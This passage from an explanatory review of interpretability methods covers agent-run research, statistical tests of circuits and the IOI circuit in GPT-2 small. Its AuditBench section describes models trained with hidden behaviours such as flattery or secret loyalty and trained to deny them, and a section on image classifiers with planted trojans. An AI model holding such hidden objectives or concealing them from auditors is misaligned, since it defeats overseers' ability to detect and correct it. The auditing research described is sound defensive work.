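Du and Chung also gave the agents two tasks that had no published paper to recover. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on unrelated data produced by another model. The agents found that the trait transferred best when training adjusted the model through added matrices of intermediate size. A human team reported the same pattern after the cutoff dates of the agents' training data, so the agents could not have recalled it. But a later study found that this shared result depended on the training settings, and that the pattern disappears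 with enough data and a learning rate tuned to each matrix size.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Researchers can avoid relying on published findings by planting something in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) used this format, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later turned it into a benchmark, *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit to the behaviour, producing 56 models in all.

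The designers knew which behaviour they had planted in each model, but the investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, knew only that there was one. It could chat with the model and set its instructions. In most conditions it also had one extra tool, which gave it either access to the model's activations or a different way to prompt the model. It then submitted ten predictions, and it succeeded if another language model judged that at least one matched the planted behaviour.

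With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3%.

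The investigator was not given the answer, but some of the people who built its tools knew it. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed the tools using 12 of the models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours. Success on the other eight behaviours is therefore better evidence that a tool works on unfamiliar cases. Allowing ten predictions also makes lucky guesses more likely, particularly for common faults such as flattery.

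People can also take part in blind tests. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used an image classifier with 16 planted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular answer when an image contains a trigger. The organizers disclosed 12 and kept the other four secret until the competition ended. One of the secret triggers was a spoon, which made the network more likely to answer "lawn mower". Entrants could use any method to guess the secret triggers, but they had no published answer to work from.

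A planted behaviour may be easier to detect than a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training techniques. The technique strongly affected how easily interpretability methods exposed a behaviour, and more realistic training often made this harder. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from earlier successes because narrow training can leave a concept active in the model even though it appears nowhere in the prompt. A tool then only has to flag what looks out of place. In the natural cases they studied, the cause was already in the prompt. Blind audits of this kind also test only whether an investigator can identify what a model does, so the investigator can succeed without learning anything about the circuit responsible.

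### A counterfactual that favours its author's hypothesis

Letting a method write its own counterfactuals removes the hints in human-written prompts, but it also lets the method choose a test that its hypothesis is likely to pass. An agent that designs its own prompt pairs, like the one Haklay and colleagues built, can do this unintentionally.

Suppose an agent is studying the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, which steer attention away from the repeated name. It suspects that these heads pass on the name itself, in effect "avoid John". It starts with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and writes a counterfactual by changing only the second "John" to "Mary". It then patches the heads' output from the counterfactual into the original, sees that the model no longer gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and concludes that its hypothesis was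 right.

The edit changes a single word but two properties. The repeated name is now Mary instead of John, and its first mention now comes first in the pair of names instead of second. If the heads passed on only a position, in effect "avoid the second name", the patched signal would become "avoid the first name". In the original sentence the first name is Mary, so the result would be the same. Two other counterfactuals separate the possibilities:

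| Counterfactual | What changes | If the heads carry only the name | If they carry only the position | Estimate from the IOI study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Name and position | Mary loses her lead | Mary loses her lead | −3.30 |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | Name | Mary loses her lead | No change | 1.32 |
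| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Position | No change | Mary loses her lead | −1.32 |

The last column uses Wang and colleagues' formula for these heads, 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, which gives a logit difference of 3.30 when both signals are intact. Reversing both lowers it by 6.60, of which 1.98 comes from reversing the name and 4.62 from reversing the position. The agent would therefore have credited the name with an effect that is mostly due to position.

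Repeating the first counterfactual with a hundred new pairs of names would not reveal the mistake, because the agent could get the same misleading result each time. Choosing the smallest edit wouldn't help either, because the one-word change is the one that mixes the two properties. A check for edits that change several things at once, like the one in CHIVE, could miss the problem if the judge looked only at the wording.

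Psychologists have studied a similar mistake in people since 1960, when Peter Wason told participants that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" and tries only triples of that kind, such as 8, 10, 12, will always be told that they fit. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which applies Wason's approach to language models, reports that only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 eventually did. Participants who more often tried triples that broke their own hypothesis tended to find the rule sooner.

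*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) cites later work by Klayman and Ha showing that testing cases that should fit a hypothesis can also refute it, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. In the IOI example, the agent expects an effect from the counterfactual that changes only the name. If the heads carried only position, there would be no effect, and the hypothesis would be refuted. But these heads carry both signals, so the agent would see the effect it expected and still have an incomplete explanation. It would find the position signal only by trying the third counterfactual, where its hypothesis predicts no change.

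### Separate prompts and independent checks

A basic precaution is to form a hypothesis on one set of prompts and test it on another. *Pando* (2026) does this in a benchmark of language models trained to follow randomly generated decision rules about inputs with ten named fields. Every agent sees the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, then has to predict the answers to inputs it hasn't seen. Because the agent chooses neither set, it can't pick examples that suit its hypothesis. The disadvantage is that random inputs may not isolate the field that matters, which a well-designed counterfactual can do.

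The test prompts for a circuit hypothesis also need a different design. If the agent in the IOI example set aside half of its one-word swaps for testing, the second half would have the same confound as the first. Before the test, the agent would do better to write down what its hypothesis and the main alternative each predict, then choose prompts on which the predictions differ. An agent that can keep trying new pairs until one works also needs a statistical correction for the number of attempts.

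Someone else can often find a better test, because they have no reason to prefer the original hypothesis. Du and Chung did something like this with one of Station's findings on subliminal learning. The agents had reported that the cat preference transferred better when training adjusted only the early layers. Du and Chung repeated the experiment with four other animals, using three random starting points for each condition. At one setting, the preference for eagles reached 65% when training adjusted only the early layers, compared with 3% when it adjusted all layers. The effect was in the same direction for all five animals, so the finding was not limited to cats.

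A second check adds more when it is more independent of the first. In CHIVE, a second agent reran each edit from a written description and reproduced about 90% of the results. This guards against effects that depend on exact wording, but the second agent was still testing the first one's idea. The investigator and the judge of the explanations also both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so they could miss the same alternative. To check a claim about a head, researchers could give another team or a different language model only the claim and access to the network, and ask for a pair of prompts that would disprove it. If the claim were "these heads pass on the name to avoid", swapping the order of Mary and John at the start of the sentence would show that it is incomplete.

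## Could a wrong hypothesis have passed?

A claim about a circuit may pass its tests because it is right or because the tests were too easy. To find out which, researchers can run the same tests on a claim they know is wrong. This is called a negative control, and a published circuit can serve as the corresponding positive control. The wrong claim might be that a random set of heads carries out the behaviour. Researchers can also test the original claim on a network with random weights, which can't do the task and so has no mechanism for it.

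Negative controls show how often wrong claims pass, but a reliable estimate takes a fair number of them. If 20 wrong claims all fail, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards for a good explanation leave only one standing. (Three of the four later wrote the study of how circuits vary between bootstrap samples.) They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of an algorithm made of logic gates and a place in the network for each gate. They searched in two directions:

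- Starting from a circuit, they ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed all the logic gates that its neurons could be computing, given their activations.
- Starting from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both A and B", they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps.

The second search used interchange interventions, the kind of swap used to train the InterpBench models. The experimenter replaces the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and makes the same swap in the matching step of the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues accepted only matches with an IIA of 100%.

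They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when they started from circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations in total. They also tried starting from algorithms. They tested only two, and both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

One neuron's activations can fit several interpretations that belong to different algorithms. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if an activation above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5.

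The totals may overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues counted two explanations as incompatible if they differed in the algorithm or in its location, so a pair that differs by a single gate counts as much as a pair with nothing in common. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates.

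These are toy networks, and nobody can search a language model this way. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They accept that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour. But it matters for rediscovery tests, because they treat the published circuit as the only right answer.

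### When the map does the computing

A larger network may spread one step of an algorithm across many neurons. In that case, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and reserve some of those coordinates for each step. They swap the reserved coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which in this work are rotations and reflections of the activations.

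Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof covers swaps of values that real inputs produce, and it makes five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
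3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The layers have enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. The activations identify the inputs, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap. Some pattern of activations makes the network produce that output, and the map can supply that pattern. The map then does the computing, and the network only passes on the result. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

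A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data, so they also trained non-linear maps, built as small reversible neural networks, on IOI in Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to") or ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to"). The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do IOI, so they don't even meet the fifth assumption. The maps also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

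The choice of map can also change where a step appears. In a second task, a small network had to check whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the intermediate steps became much harder to find in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished using them. That difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps.

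Flexible maps did not make every hypothesis pass. One algorithm for the second task copies the first vector and works out the answer from there, and its IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. But Sutter and colleagues found signs that the network kept the first vector's identity, and suspect that their map was too small to use it. A failure can therefore come from the map as well as the hypothesis.

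### Limits on the map

The natural reply is to limit the map so that it can't solve the task itself. Results from the 410-million-parameter model partly support this. The model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The linear map came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score broadly followed the model's progress. A test with the linear map can therefore distinguish a model that does IOI from one that doesn't.

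This doesn't settle how strict the limit should be. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. A linear map could miss a step stored that way, leading researchers to reject a correct hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for IOI but say they can't formally justify the choice. They know of no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

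Testing on unfamiliar material is another possible limit. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy fell sharply when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of names from the model. Researchers could report the score on new names, along with the score the same kind of map reaches on a random network. A high score on the trained model would then count only to the extent that it exceeded the score on the random network.

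The IOI circuit largely avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of whole heads instead of training a map. Their circuit could still be one of several that fit the evidence.

### Statistical tests of six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned informal standards for circuits into statistical tests. Each test rejects its null hypothesis only if the data would be unlikely under that hypothesis.

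| Test | Null hypothesis | Result the circuit needs |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit does better than the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%) | Not rejected |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant connections | Not rejected |
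| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

In the first three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit can pass either because it is good or because the test had too little data to detect its faults. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. In the last two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not special, so passing is positive evidence for the circuit.

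The minimality test includes a negative control. To measure the effect of removing an irrelevant connection, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than, and 1,000 times for the other circuits. If removing a connection from the original circuit changed the score no more than removing these random ones did, that connection was probably unnecessary.

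| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring completion, in a four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Pass in the main text, fail in the appendix |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the Greater-Than circuit on 7%. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. The original teams may not be responsible for all of these removable connections, because Shi and colleagues used the set-up from the ACDC paper, in which Conmy and colleagues had linked whole groups of IOI heads to one another.

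The circuits did much better against random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model. This rules out luck, but random circuits are easy to beat because they usually lack something the task needs. A circuit from a quick gradient ranking, or one that a rival hypothesis predicts, would be a stronger control.

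When Shi and colleagues ran the necessity test by replacing activations with counterfactual ones, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

### Looking at the results early

Such tests usually assume that the researcher settled on the hypothesis and the number of prompts beforehand. In practice, people often look at the results after a hundred prompts, decide whether to continue and perhaps adjust the circuit. A test with a 5% error rate gives a wrong claim one chance in twenty of passing. If the researcher tries 20 wrong circuits, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

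1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Checking one set of results repeatedly as it grows is less likely to let a wrong claim pass than running the same number of tests on separate data, because each check shares most of its data with the one before. Each extra check still raises the chance that a wrong claim passes.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy called anytime-valid inference. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable for a sample size that the researcher fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true average. The researcher can therefore look after every test and stop at any point. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible looks:

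δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), with an interval of ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n) after n tests.

The shares δₙ add up to δ. For a score between 0 and 1, an ordinary interval of this type is ±0.043 after 1,000 tests. The confidence sequence gives ±0.095, which is wider because it has to stay valid however often the experimenter looks at the results.

A second version needs fewer tests because it treats them as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one coin and keeps betting that the true average is not 0.90. If it is 0.90, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins. Once the gambler has 20, the researcher can rule out 0.90. The same reasoning applies to every other possible average. The gambler reaches 20 coins sooner when scores vary little. For a 13-head IOI circuit, this method needed 102 tests to establish a score of at least 0.90, whereas the simple version needed 1,875.

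Researchers who notice a weakness may also want to test it more often, which would make the plain average too pessimistic. Asiaee corrects for this with weights, so that if one kind of test is run twice as often as planned, each of its results counts half as much. Choosing the best of many circuits needs a separate correction, such as dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates. If a researcher edits a circuit after seeing it fail, the edited circuit is another candidate, and the old circuit's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

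A wrong hypothesis can pass a valid statistical test if the test uses the wrong metric. In these experiments, the IOI score is the share of the lost logit difference that returns when the experimenter runs a counterfactual prompt and restores the circuit's heads to their original activations. The three name mover heads alone scored 0.964, compared with 0.972 for the 13-head circuit, and 110 tests were enough to establish that the name movers' score was at least 0.90. Someone who believed that the name movers do the whole task alone could present this result as certified support. But the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, and restoring the name movers' original output also restores the effect of the S-inhibition heads on it.

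The choice of interventions matters just as much. Asiaee also compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a version that kept half of the units in one layer, while swapping some of those units' activations between images. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers using the method must declare which swaps they used, but the method can't determine which swaps are the right test of the claim.

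### Prompts that the IOI algorithm should get wrong

A hypothesis can also be tested on kinds of prompts that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm for IOI drops any name that repeats, so repeating the right answer should cause more errors. To test this, they added a distracting sentence that repeats it. In one prompt, David and Elizabeth are at a school, David has a good day, and Elizabeth then gives somebody a bone. The right answer is David, whose name now appears twice. With the distraction, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without it.

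The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, which is evidence for the account, although the team conceded that they could have found such prompts by trial and error. But the prompts repeat both names, so a model that simply dropped every repeated name would have none left to choose from. The model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by testing the circuit as well as the model. Their first variant, DoubleIO, puts a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual prompt, so both names appear twice. The second, TripleIO, adds another sentence with a third "Mary", so a rule that drops the most repeated name would give John. The table shows the average logit difference over 200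 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference corresponds to a probability of about 89% for Mary in a choice between Mary and John. The model's preference for Mary weakened as her name appeared more often, but the circuit's hardly did. The published circuit therefore did best, relative to the model, on the prompts that should have been hardest for its algorithm.

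Nainani and colleagues traced this to the mean ablation of everything outside the circuit. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because Mary's name is never repeated in ordinary IOI prompts. Mean ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated, leaving the circuit with a signal to avoid only "John". For example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second "John".

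On ordinary IOI prompts, the same averages remove nothing the circuit needs, so the circuit's faithfulness of 0.90 looks reassuring. Testing more prompts from the original templates could not have revealed the problem.

### What survives of the IOI account

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching search to see how the full model handles the variants. The name mover heads again had the largest positive effects on the output, and the S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. The same earlier heads fed into the S-inhibition heads, but they now carried signals about both repeated names. The new circuits for DoubleIO and TripleIO contained exactly the same 26 heads as the original.

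This is good evidence that the heads and their main roles are not an artefact of the original template. But the search was guided. It started from the published circuit and used the original sequence of receivers, so it could have missed a mechanism that uses other routes. The new circuits also leave something out, since they reached only 77% and 78% of the full model's logit difference.

The published list of connections holds up less well. The DoubleIO circuit needed ten extra connections to carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit needed another ten for the third. Without these extra connections, the circuit describes the model only on prompts where Mary's name appears once.

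The three-step algorithm is the weakest part of the account. It works as a summary for sentences with one repeated name, but it doesn't explain which name the model predicts when both repeat. The order of the names seems to matter. On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. One previous token head, 2.2, attended about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that it helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses. They left the details to later work.

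An agent that was given the original IOI prompts and reported the three-step algorithm would match the published account. If it also had to predict what GPT-2 small does on DoubleIO before running the model, it could not do so from that algorithm.
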